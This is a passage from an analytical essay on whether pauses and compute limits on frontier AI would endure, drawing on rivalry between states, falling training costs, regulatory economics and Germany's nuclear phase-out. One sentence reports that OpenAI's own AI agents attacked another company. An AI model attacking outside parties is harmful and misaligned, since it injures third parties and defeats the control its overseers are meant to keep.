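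He was right that stricter demands would follow as AI improved. Yudkowsky was already calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium in 2023, but since then Scher and colleagues have set out an international agreement for a halt, and members of Congress have taken up the idea of stopping AI's growth. Koopman and Frazier (2026), in *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers*, report that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill in March 2026 to halt data centre construction.

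The American order against Anthropic's frontier models in June 2026 is the clearest case of a government halting such models. It gives his prediction less support, because access returned within weeks. However, this restriction was unusually easy to lift. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Anthropic pointed out that people could already reproduce the vulnerability in question on rival systems, so keeping the order would have protected very little. A pause on training that every leading country observed would be much harder to dismiss as useless, and no government has yet had to decide whether to end one.

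## The case that AI is too valuable for restrictions to last

A government that had to decide whether to end a pause might well end it too early, as the third camp expects. A country that halts frontier training gives up income, military strength and perhaps medical progress for as long as the halt lasts, and its rivals may give up nothing. On this view, some official will sooner or later decide that these losses are too great, whatever the state of safety research. A restriction can also fail without being repealed, if officials grant too many exemptions or keep a limit in law while cheaper methods make it ineffective.

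### Rivalry between states

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) describes how American and Chinese officials came to treat safety rules as a handicap in the AI race. He calls the decision to win first and deal with the risks later the Regulation Sacrifice. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI in 2025, for example, he said America would beat China by out-innovating it and warned against European-style rules. China dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI before issuing them in July 2023. International agreements have suffered as well. Abiri says the only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a 2023 AI safety summit, was to meet again.

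Abiri thinks the policy is a mistake because he rejects the three assumptions it depends on: that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules slow developers down considerably, and that arriving first makes a country safer. His evidence against the first dates from early 2025. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent to 1.7 percent in thirteen months, although the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing power.

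A lead that lasts only months is a poor reason to abandon safety rules. But it also makes a national pause more likely to collapse early, since politicians would come under pressure almost at once.

His evidence on the second assumption is less useful here because it comes from rules that let business continue. Financial start-ups raised more money under a British scheme that let them test products under supervision, and he credits California's zero-emission rules with the rise of Tesla. A pause on training, by contrast, is meant to slow developers down.

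The Chinese rules are better evidence that a restriction can survive a race. The government kept its security assessments and content controls, and Baidu held back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. These rules protect the Communist Party's control over what people read, which the Party values more than speed. A safety restriction might also last if a country's leaders feared AI as much as the Party fears dissent.

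### Developers who move abroad

Developers can also escape a national restriction by moving abroad, as people move money abroad to avoid taxes. Matthew Barnett compared a country that defects from restrictions to a tax haven, and thought it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

Companies often tell governments that they could move. Anthropic told the US government in 2025 that American developers might have to relocate overseas if they couldn't get enough energy, and that authoritarian regimes were already courting them. OpenAI told the British government that companies choose where to train models partly by how clear and easy to follow the rules are. In one survey, 43 percent of British technology founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. None of this is strong evidence that companies would leave, since a threat to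 leave is easy to make and helps in bargaining. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's lag in technology mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets, and much less on digital regulation.

An AI haven would also be harder to set up than a tax haven, which needs little more than legislation and legal expertise. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett (not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate), says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. A small number of factories make virtually all the high-end chips, and those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and machinery. Most of the chips already sold, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. Governments that control this supply could cut off an AI haven's chips,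 while finance ministries have no comparable means of stopping a tax haven.

This advantage may shrink once a ban looks likely. Peter Barnett warns that states expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips, so a long public debate about a ban could create the havens that later undermine it. The engineers might not have to move. Nora Belrose, the opponent of a pause in the 2023 debate, expected illegal laboratories to open in the countries that paused and to train their models remotely on machines in countries that had not.

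### Lobbies and customers

A company that stays put can try to get the rule changed. Private investors put an estimated $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI, according to figures Abiri takes from Stanford's AI Index and the RAND Corporation. Anyone who invested in the hope of better models has a reason to oppose a ban on training them.

The companies have so far mostly sought relief from rules milder than a ban. In 2025 Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that state rules could damage American competitiveness and national security. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that May, but it never became law, so such pressure does not always succeed.

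Campaign money can influence legislators even when no restriction is up for a vote, because they can guess who would pay for their opponents' advertisements. The amount spent is a poor measure of this influence, since a company whose threat is believable may not have to spend anything.

Organisations that depend on AI could become allies of AI companies in opposing restrictions. Peter Barnett rates the influence of AI companies as reversible but society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and each makes the other worse. A hospital that has reorganised its work around an AI system will object if it loses the system, and the supplier will pass the objection on to ministers. Governments may also become dependent if taxes on the industry pay for pensions, or if ministries have replaced their staff with software.

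But customers mostly defend models they already use, and the halt Scher and colleagues propose would leave those running. Investors are more likely to fight a halt on training, because they have paid for growth that current models may not deliver.

### The falling cost of a given capability

A limit on training compute can fail even if everyone obeys it. Suppose a government fears the abilities of a system that took 10²⁶ operations to train, a size that the largest training runs have probably now exceeded, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). To be safe, it bans all runs above 10²⁴ operations. If better methods cut the number of operations needed by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a system with the same abilities takes 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ operations to train.

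If the compute needed to train a given system falls threefold each year, a system that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP needs 10²⁶ / 27 after three years, or about 4 × 10²⁴, which is still over the legal limit. If it falls sixfold each year, the system needs 10²⁶ / 216, or about 5 × 10²³, which is under the limit. Anyone with enough chips could then legally train the system that the limit was meant to prevent.

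| Yearly fall in computation needed | Needed after three years | Time until the system fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

Nobody knows which row is right. The safety report gives a range of two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study, while Peter Barnett, writing in August 2026, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared the computation that models of similar estimated ability needed at different times. It found yearly falls of between twofold and 400-fold, with a median of around tenfold, but it had little data and describes the method as "quite unreliable".

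A threshold may erode more slowly than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more computation the larger the training run is. One was the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Developers were enlarging their training runs about fourfold a year, so they got more out of both changes every year. If a cap stopped the runs from growing, part of the yearly gain might disappear. The paper's finding rests partly on extrapolation, however, and a future improvement might work just as well in small runs.

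To hold the permitted level of ability constant, the government would have to lower its limit as fast as methods improve. Three threefold cuts would bring a limit of 10²⁴ operations down to about 4 × 10²². Each cut would give the developers newly caught by it a reason to fight the next one. Unlike most legal restrictions, a fixed computing threshold loosens if the legislature does nothing.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett put the cost of 10²⁴ operations at around $1 million. At that price, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million. If costs fell threefold each year, an equally capable system would cost about $4 million three years later, which many medium-sized companies could afford. The price of computation has also halved every two to three years since 1945. Barnett therefore estimated that even if a ban on hardware made chips eleven times as expensive, continued progress might bring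 the price back down within a decade.

The concentrated chip supply helps only while dangerous systems need a lot of chips. Peter Barnett thinks limits on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. He therefore expects governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Since relatively few people can advance the frontier, inspectors might keep track of them and interview them regularly. That may be feasible, but it is a much bigger imposition than a limit on data centres, and some researchers would move to countries that refused to cooperate.

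### Whether a failed pause would backfire

Belrose argued in 2023 that trying a pause that is going to collapse might be worse than doing nothing. She distinguished the pause that advocates would impose if they could from the one that governments would probably adopt. She expected the latter to leave out some important countries and let chip development continue. As those countries caught up, pressure to lift the pause would mount, and governments would find it hard to lift it gradually.

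She thought the pause would do harm while it lasted by confining safety researchers to old models. She argued that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and their theories did little to improve understanding of how to align one. A pause would bring back those conditions, while less careful developers carried on in secret or abroad. Hardware would also keep improving, adding to the compute overhang. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty.

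A pause that collapses early would not cause all of these harms. At Belrose's rate, hardware improves only about 1.7-fold in two years, so an enormous overhang would build up only during the long pauses that she thinks governments are unlikely to sustain. Better methods and a larger stock of chips could still make the jump after a short pause uncomfortable. Her point about research is also weaker than it was in 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4. They would now have models that Amodei considers far more instructive.

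Her worry about a rushed ending has held up better. A government that lifts a restriction because a rival is advancing is unlikely to follow a careful schedule, since it would lose more ground with every month of caution.

### Valuable technologies that societies held back

The third camp assumes that people will pursue a technology once it is valuable enough. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes this by listing technologies that she thinks people have greatly slowed for safety or ethical reasons. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues the genetic modification of humans, although it might make a country more competitive and governments never explicitly coordinated to avoid it. People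 can also be slow to develop a technology that nobody objects to. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought".

Her organisation, AI Impacts, has studied a few such cases more closely. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. Its list of cases, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, values artificial cooling of the climate at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. It estimates that deliberately infecting volunteers with COVID-19 to test vaccines would have been worth a similar amount in total and saved 100,000 to a million lives. It values nuclear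 power at $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

The project looks for cases of restraint, so it can show that restraint is possible but not how often it happens. The sums are also values to the world as a whole. Rick Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, says the biggest reason for doubt is that nobody knows how much of this value the people making the decisions could have captured. Faster vaccine trials might have saved many lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more from them. A cooler climate would benefit billions of people, but nobody could charge them for it.

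Suppose a restriction on AI costs ten million future patients $1,000 each and costs one company $1 billion. Together the patients lose ten times as much as the company. But they don't know they are among those affected, and few people would give up a week to recover $1,000, whereas the company could sensibly spend $50 million to get the restriction repealed. A politician would hear a great deal from the company and almost nothing from the patients. AI's value to society therefore does little to end a restriction unless some of that value goes to people organised enough to demand repeal.

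Korzekwa expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and the people who invested $109 billion in a single year apparently agree. Grace's examples are therefore good evidence that a restriction can last despite an enormous benefit to the public, but weaker evidence that it can last despite opposition from a rich industry. Nuclear power is a difficult case for the third camp, because several countries turned away from it even though it had an industry to defend it.

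Geoengineering, on the other hand, shows how quickly a norm can collapse. Scientists treated the subject as taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. Opponents still obstruct the experiments that would have to precede its use, so only the norm against discussing it has collapsed. AI researchers have discussed their technology openly for years, and Korzekwa doubts that a taboo could work in a field where so many people have already invested their careers.

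### What would show that value is winning

The third camp would have good evidence if a government lifted or stopped enforcing a restriction on profitable training while its own safety experts still thought the danger was real. The evidence would be stronger if officials gave lost income or a rival's progress as their reason. For a computing threshold, the equivalent would be a legislature leaving the number unchanged for years after its advisers had warned that developers could now reach the forbidden abilities without exceeding it. Many other apparent victories would prove little, since a government may also repeal a rule that never stopped anyone, or lift a restriction because the danger turned out to be small.

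If a country kept its companies from training better models for several years while a rival visibly pulled ahead, that would count against the third camp's view.

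## Why regulations are hard to repeal, and when they are repealed

No restriction on frontier AI has yet lasted long enough to show whether a government would keep one while a rival pulled ahead. Economists studying older kinds of regulation have worked out several reasons why a rule can outlive its purpose, but they know less about how rules end. Sam Peltzman, a contributor to *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), says the field still lacks a good theory of why regulation begins or stops.

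### The ratchet after a crisis

The idea of a regulatory ratchet draws heavily on the economic historian Robert Higgs and his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. Higgs explains in *Government Growth* that a government takes on extra powers during a war or depression and afterwards gives up many but not all of them. Some survive in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, where later officials can use them. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Public opinion also shifts, and many Americans who opposed big government in 1930 had come to accept it after fifteen years of depression and war.

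Higgs's spending figures fit the wartime part of this story well. Between 1913 and 1920, government spending rose from 12.7 to 26.2 percent of national output in Britain, but only from 10.4 to 10.9 percent in Sweden, which stayed out of the war. By 1996, though, Sweden's share had reached 64 percent, the highest of the seventeen rich countries he discusses, while Britain's was 43 percent. So a country can have a very large government without fighting a world war, and Higgs also gives weight to urbanisation, interest groups and ideology. His figures are also limited because spending is a poor measure of how much a government forbids.

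According to the ratchet theory, a government would lift most of a pause on AI but keep the rest, perhaps the chip registry and the agency that ran it, which would make a second pause easier to impose than the first.

### Why a regulator prefers to refuse

A near miss can tighten the law as much as a disaster. *New Rules for New Drugs* (Edgar and Rothman, 1990) describes how the United States changed its drug law after thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed widely in Europe, turned out to cause birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had delayed its approval, so the country avoided the worst of the harm, although some 20,000 Americans had taken the drug in loosely run trials. Until then, a company could sell a new drug after submitting safety data unless the FDA objected. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for FDA approval and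 to prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. Kelsey received the highest award for government service, while officials received no awards for approving good drugs.

Milton Friedman, in remarks reproduced by Econlib, thought career incentives were enough to explain the FDA's caution. Like the minister in the hypothetical two-year freeze, an FDA official can lose her job over a harmful approval but not over a cure she blocked. Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s, gives an example. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

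Miller's story is one anecdote from a critic of the FDA. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of quantitative research, found ten studies that mainly measured how fast the agency decides. It warns that findings about speed may not apply to whether the agency approves a drug.

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, an essay that retells Miller's story, argues that approving a bad drug is easier to correct than blocking a good one. Patients who fall ill complain and the drug's reputation collapses, whereas nobody complains about a cure they have never heard of. The asymmetry argument for restricting AI makes the opposite claim, that wrongly allowing a system is the harder mistake to correct. The essay's point about bad drugs doesn't apply to AI if a bad system could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Its point about unknown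 cures still applies, because officials who wrongly block a safe system will hear little about it. People who favour caution can still argue that wrongly blocking a safe system is a risk worth taking, but they can't expect that mistake to correct itself.

Excessive caution can be corrected if its victims know who they are. People with AIDS did, and many expected to die before the usual trials had finished. In May 1987 the FDA issued rules that let companies sell experimental drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. In the most urgent cases, the agency could refuse only if the evidence gave no reasonable basis for thinking the drug "may be effective", or showed an unreasonable extra risk. Activists kept up the pressure, and the editors of the Wall Street Journal, who already favoured deregulation, took their side.

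But Congress kept the 1962 law's requirement that companies prove a drug works, which the Journal wanted it to drop, and patients got exceptions to the rule instead. Edgar and Rothman think even these exceptions took a crisis of unprecedented intensity, because rules can survive on familiarity long after people stop believing in the reasons for them. The FDA's changes in the 1990s, especially the fees it began to charge companies, needed no such crisis. According to the essay critical of the agency, these changes reduced the number of good drugs it held back, and the share of approved drugs later withdrawn from the market did not rise.

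### Veto points

A bill to repeal an American regulation normally has to get past committees, both houses of Congress and the president. Most bills also need sixty votes in the Senate to end debate. Suppose sixty senators pass a licensing law for AI, and ten of them later turn against it. The Senate, now evenly split, would no longer pass the law, but it can't repeal it until ten more senators change their minds. These hurdles also make restrictions hard to pass, so American restrictions on AI will probably be rare and long-lived.

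An agency can withdraw its own rules without Congress, but it must be able to defend the decision in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that an agency in the Reagan administration had not given adequate reasons for rescinding a requirement that cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. An agency that wanted to lift a safety rule on frontier AI models might likewise have to show why the rule was no longer needed, and nobody is sure what evidence would show that.

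In 1970 and 1971, Peltzman served on a White House committee that wanted more competition among railways and trucking companies, whose prices and routes the government controlled. The largest railway had just gone bankrupt, and economists had long understood what was wrong. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against any change, while the railways and the firms that shipped goods did little to support reform, though they stood to gain from it. Peltzman thinks established interests often prefer a system they have learned to work with, because reform makes that knowledge worthless. The plan ended when the leader of the Republican minority in the House told the committee that most members had truckers and a union branch in their districts and that the plan had to be dropped.

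That leader was Gerald Ford, who as president in 1975 told his advisers to make the same reform their highest priority. According to Peltzman, Congress had enacted all of it within five years. The rules had already been inefficient, but keeping them was now costing Congress money, because in the meantime the government had taken over the bankrupt railway at a cost of several billion dollars. Inflation had also made lower prices politically valuable.

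### Firms that come to profit from a rule

The truckers defended regulation because it protected them from competition. Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He thought firms usually want control over who may enter their market more than anything else from government, including cash, which would attract newcomers who would take a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. More than 5,000 applications for trucking certificates arrived every year, yet the number of federally licensed carriers kept falling.

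Stigler also tested whether the limits that states set on truck weights in the early 1930s followed economic interests. States tended to allow heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances (and so faced less competition from trucks), and where the roads were better. All three relationships were statistically significant. Officials who cared only about the roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better ones. But it is hard to find a public-spirited reason for the rule in Texas and Louisiana, which limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

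Stigler's claim that regulation is, as a rule, acquired by industry and run mainly for its benefit is too strong. Cary Coglianese, writing in ProMarket, uses it as his main example of how Stigler overclaims. Peltzman points out that industries fought many of the consumer, labour and environmental laws of the twentieth century, and only afterwards gained influence over how agencies applied them. For repeal, though, it hardly matters who wanted the rule at first, because a company that opposed licensing may defend it once it holds a licence.

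*The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) explains why beneficiaries can defend a regulation so stubbornly. Suppose that scarcity makes an AI licence worth an extra $100 million in profit every year. Investors who want a 10 percent return will pay about $1 billion for it. The original holder keeps that $1 billion, and the buyer earns only an ordinary return. Repeal would cost the buyer $1 billion even though the rule never gave him an unusual profit, so he will feel, with some justification, that he is defending his savings.

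Some economists have measured whether regulation shuts out competitors. The EU began enforcing its data protection law, the GDPR, in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked how more than 27,000 leading websites used outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics firms. A week after enforcement began, the sites' use of vendors for visitors from the EU had fallen by 15 percent. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, largely because Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but the law's effect persisted among advertising vendors.

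*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect on small developers, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. The law drove out about a third of the available apps, and the number of new ones fell by half. Stigler's theory predicts fewer entrants, but it also requires that the firms that gained lobby to keep the rule, and neither study examined whether they did.

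The law professor Eric Goldman expects AI regulation to lead to more regulation. In *The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI*, Pethokoukis quotes his argument that compliance costs will leave a few large companies, whose power will then prompt regulators to intervene further, raising costs again. If he is right, the power of those companies would give regulators a new reason to intervene even after the original fear had faded.

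### What the AI companies' support for regulation shows

At least one of those large companies, OpenAI, is asking for more regulation. In September 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory national safety rules that depend on what a model can do. He also endorsed four Californian bills, two of which, SB 813 and AB 1405, create official standards for people who audit AI systems. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the governor signed both the same day, despite opposition from the Business Software Alliance, a trade association that feared a separate Californian regime.

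Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, gives the self-interested reading. OpenAI had just asked California to require monitoring of models during training and stronger security throughout development. It said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Having paid for them, it would gain if competitors had to pay too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules could become a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had made much the same point in 2025, when it lobbied against California's earlier safety law, SB 53, and warned that large firms can absorb compliance costs but young ones often can't. (Lehane now lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI has supported.)

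The sincere reading is that OpenAI changed its mind because its own agents had attacked another company. Lehane says the company reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. He wants the strictest rules to cover only a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories, and denies wanting to entrench those laboratories. Kimura thinks both readings may be true.

It is hard to tell whether a company supports a rule out of caution or self-interest by asking who gains, because a careful company also needs its rivals to share the burden, or it will fall behind. Support for a rule that hurt OpenAI more than its competitors would be better evidence of its motives. Its endorsements of the Californian bills are very weak evidence, because the legislature had already passed them and neither requires a developer to have an audit. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation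 Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a developer that chooses to have one may reduce its legal liability. OpenAI's request for compulsory monitoring is better evidence of sincerity, because monitoring would burden it more.

Whether or not the request is sincere, granting it would be hard to undo. Lehane writes of a closing window in which to establish "durable safeguards". This is close to Higgs's account of how emergency rules come to last, except that Lehane intends the safeguards to last, though he wants the rules to evolve as the technology does. An exemption for small companies would also solve only part of Stigler's problem, because a start-up would face the full cost of compliance just as it became good enough to compete with OpenAI.

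A cap on training could protect incumbents more directly. If companies are allowed to keep selling existing models that exceed the cap, but nobody is allowed to build new ones as good, the cap works like a quota for the existing sellers. Those sellers would have to weigh that protection against the growth their investors expect.

### Airline deregulation

Soon after Stigler wrote, Congress abolished one of his examples, the Civil Aeronautics Board. The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 phased out the board's control of routes and fares, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

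Most airlines and their unions opposed airline deregulation, although United, the largest airline, came to support it. Economists, Presidents Ford and Carter, and Senator Edward Kennedy, who held hearings in 1975, pushed for it. Consumer advocates and business groups that otherwise agreed on little also supported it. The airlines had less to lose from deregulation because regulation had not been as profitable as it was supposed to be. Since they could not compete on price, they competed by flying more often with emptier planes, which used up much of the profit that regulated fares were meant to bring.

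The evidence that mattered most was a simple comparison of fares. The board had no power over flights within a single state, and airlines that flew only within California or Texas charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines did for trips of similar length. The established airlines answered that conditions in California were special, but passengers could understand the comparison without knowing any economics. In 1977 Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of the board. Kahn approved discount fares and opened routes before Congress changed the law. Airline profits rose in 1978, which made it harder to argue that competition would ruin the industry.

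Congress deregulated airline fares in 1978, forty years after it created the Civil Aeronautics Board and thirteen years after Michael Levine described, in a law journal, the lower fares on flights within California, which the board did not regulate. Congress kept safety regulation in place. The Federal Aviation Administration retained its authority to certify aircraft, and nobody with influence proposed to take it away. Airline deregulation is therefore a good precedent for repealing a rule that has come to serve an industry, but a weak one for repealing a precaution.

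### How often agencies end

Airline deregulation is famous partly because deregulation is unusual. Herbert Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, found that of 175 American federal organisations that existed in 1923, 148, or about 85 percent, still existed fifty years later. David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62 percent of the agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997. The two results can be reconciled because Kaufman started with organisations that were already established, while Lewis followed new ones from their creation and so included those that failed young. An AI agency would probably be easiest to abolish in its first few years.

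Neither count measures how many rules ended. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission at the end of 1995, it gave the commission's remaining powers over railways to a new board. A formal repeal can even tighten the law. In September 2026 California repealed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which protected children's data online, and replaced it with a law that Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes as similar but stricter.

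### When a restriction gives way

A large potential gain is not enough to bring about repeal, since the shippers who stayed quiet in 1971 had as much to gain then as later. In each case where a rule gave way, somebody with influence could see the harm it was doing. With air fares, people saw it by comparing places where the rule applied with places where it didn't. With drugs, the people who saw it were patients who knew they had little time left. Foreign AI models could allow a similar comparison unless a ban covered them too, and people who are already ill might campaign for AI research as AIDS patients did for drugs.

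Repeal was also easier because officials could loosen a rule a little first. Kahn let airlines cut some fares, and the FDA gave the sickest patients earlier access to drugs. People can see the benefit of cheaper tickets within weeks, but a partial loosening of AI rules would provide much less evidence if the fear is of a rare catastrophe. Suppose critics think that allowing larger training runs carries a 1 percent risk of disaster each year. Even if they are right, there is about a 95 percent chance of no disaster in the first five years, so five years without one should hardly change their minds.

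## Nuclear power in Germany and the United States

Between 2002 and 2011 the German parliament voted to phase out nuclear power, postponed the phase-out, and then brought it forward. Each change took only an ordinary act of parliament. By late 2026 another act would not have been enough to restart the reactors, because crews were taking them apart. The United States never banned reactors, but utilities there ordered no more that century after 1978, and people still disagree about how much regulation was to blame.

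### Germany's changes of mind

In 2000 Germany's government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to end nuclear power, and parliament put the agreement into law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and capped how much more electricity each existing one could produce, allowing an average life of 32 years (IAEA 2013). Owners could transfer these allowances between plants, so nobody could forecast exactly when a given reactor would close.

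At this stage, a new majority only had to raise the quantities of electricity allotted to reactors to reverse the policy, and Angela Merkel's coalition raised them in December 2010. BASE's *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, an official history from the federal office for nuclear waste, explains that the 2002 decision had never rested on a lasting consensus. Even so, Merkel's coalition, the government most inclined to undo the phase-out, kept the ban on new reactors and only postponed the phase-out.

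The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan began on 11 March 2011. Three days later the German government announced a three-month moratorium, during which the country's oldest reactors would stay off the grid while experts re-examined the whole fleet. Ending the moratorium would have taken little effort, because the reactors were intact, they had fuel and crews, and their owners wanted to run them.

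In May, a fairly reassuring technical review by Germany's Reactor Safety Commission found that the plants had better protection against flooding and power failure than Fukushima, although some of the older ones had little protection against an aircraft crash. But a separate ethics commission concluded that the country could give up nuclear power within a decade, and Merkel followed its advice. According to World Nuclear News' *Last decade of German nuclear power*, she planned to close the remaining reactors by 2022 without restarting the seven that the moratorium had shut. The government had set out to learn whether the reactors were safe, but it ended up acting on the finding that Germany could manage without them.

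The law of August 2011 cancelled the extension and added fixed closing dates. Eight reactors immediately lost the right to produce power. A court in Hesse later held that the state had unlawfully ordered the Biblis plant to close for the moratorium, but by then the new law had closed Biblis permanently.

Reversal now required another act of parliament and owners willing to invest in plants with only a few years left. The owners went to court, and in 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the fixed dates partly violated their property rights because some companies could not use up their 2002 quantities in time (excerpted in OGEL, an energy-law journal). It let the cancellation of the 2010 extension stand. The owners received about €2.4 billion in compensation under a 2021 settlement, but they did not get their reactors back. Clean Energy Wire's *An 'historic achievement'* (2021) takes its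 title from how the environment ministry was already describing the exit that June.

### The energy crisis of 2022

Germany closed three of its last six reactors on the last day of 2021, eight weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The six had produced 11.9 percent of the country's electricity that year, according to the industry association KernD (2022).

The dispute over the reactors that had just closed was legal. The government held that reviving them would amount to issuing a new licence, so they would have to meet the standard of the EPR, a much newer reactor design, which was technically impossible. KernD replied that only the right to produce power had lapsed, and that the operating licence stayed in force until a plant received its dismantling permit. If so, a short act of parliament could have brought the reactors back, whereas the government's view implied that this option had ended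 when they closed a few weeks earlier. Parliament did not try, so the courts never had to decide. The government's reasoning would make shutdowns hard to reverse in any industry where old installations may keep running under old rules but must meet new ones if they stop.

The argument over the three reactors still running was mostly about fuel. The economics ministry said there was not enough to keep them going. *Ennyi volt, végül csak elismerték* (Világgazdaság, 2026), a Hungarian article based on reports in the German publications Welt and Cicero, reports that Westinghouse, the supplier, said officials had never asked whether it could deliver sooner, although it could have. Ten days after the invasion, someone in the ministry had written that the nuclear debate should be closed by Tuesday. One expert's memo suggested looking into a limited extension, but it reportedly never got from the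 office of the state secretary, Patrick Graichen, to the minister. Critics of the exit selected these leaks, so the leaks may leave out officials who took the option more seriously.

In late 2022 parliament did extend the reactors' operation, by three and a half months. BASE notes that the extension applied regardless of how much electricity each plant was still allowed to generate. But the law did not allow new fuel, so the reactors ran on what was already in them and closed on 15 April 2023. Germany had meanwhile brought back coal-fired power stations, which emit carbon and cause deaths from air pollution. Világgazdaság reports that in November 2026 Graichen conceded that the reactors would have supplied more electricity at fairly low cost if they had kept running. He had opposed keeping them, which makes the admission more credible than the same claim from a nuclear company.

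### When the question became physical

In *Wiederinbetriebnahme alter Atomkraftwerke* (2025), Wolfgang Renneberg, a former head of reactor safety at the federal environment ministry, notes that every German reactor has lost its right to produce power and treats this as the end of the nuclear era. Parliament could legally restore that right with a vote, but the condition of the plants is the harder problem.

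Isar 2 in Bavaria was one of the last three reactors to close. Workers removed its fuel, and the state issued a dismantling permit in March 2024. According to Antenne Bayern's *Der Rückbau von Isar und die Frage*, the last permit followed in October 2026 and covers the reactor vessel. By then workers were cutting up the vessel's internal parts and preparing to remove the steam generators. When legislators asked whether there was a point of no return, Bavaria's government replied that a restart becomes more expensive the longer dismantling goes on (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2025). That is probably right, and it means there is no particular day by which a government must decide.

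The workforce is shrinking as well. The Bavarian state government counted about 220 full-time employees at Isar 2 and just over 400 at Gundremmingen, which has two reactors. The Isar workers are 50 years old on average, and their employer, PreussenElektra, expects to be short of skilled workers even for the dismantling. The company is planning for batteries, data centres or perhaps nuclear fusion on the site.

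While in opposition, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) asked for a halt to dismantling at the last three plants so that a newly elected government could still decide what to do with them, according to Regensburger Nachrichten's *Union will den Rückbau der Atomkraftwerke stoppen*, but they did not get one. They took office in 2025, and a year later a parliamentary committee considered a motion from the far-right AfD to return to nuclear power. *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (Koller and Cezanne, 2026) records that every other party rejected it. The Christian Democrats said there was no point in mourning the exit, since dismantling was already far advanced. The party may have wanted a restart and run out of time. Or it may have found the cause more attractive in opposition, or preferred not to vote with the AfD, and used the dismantling as an excuse.

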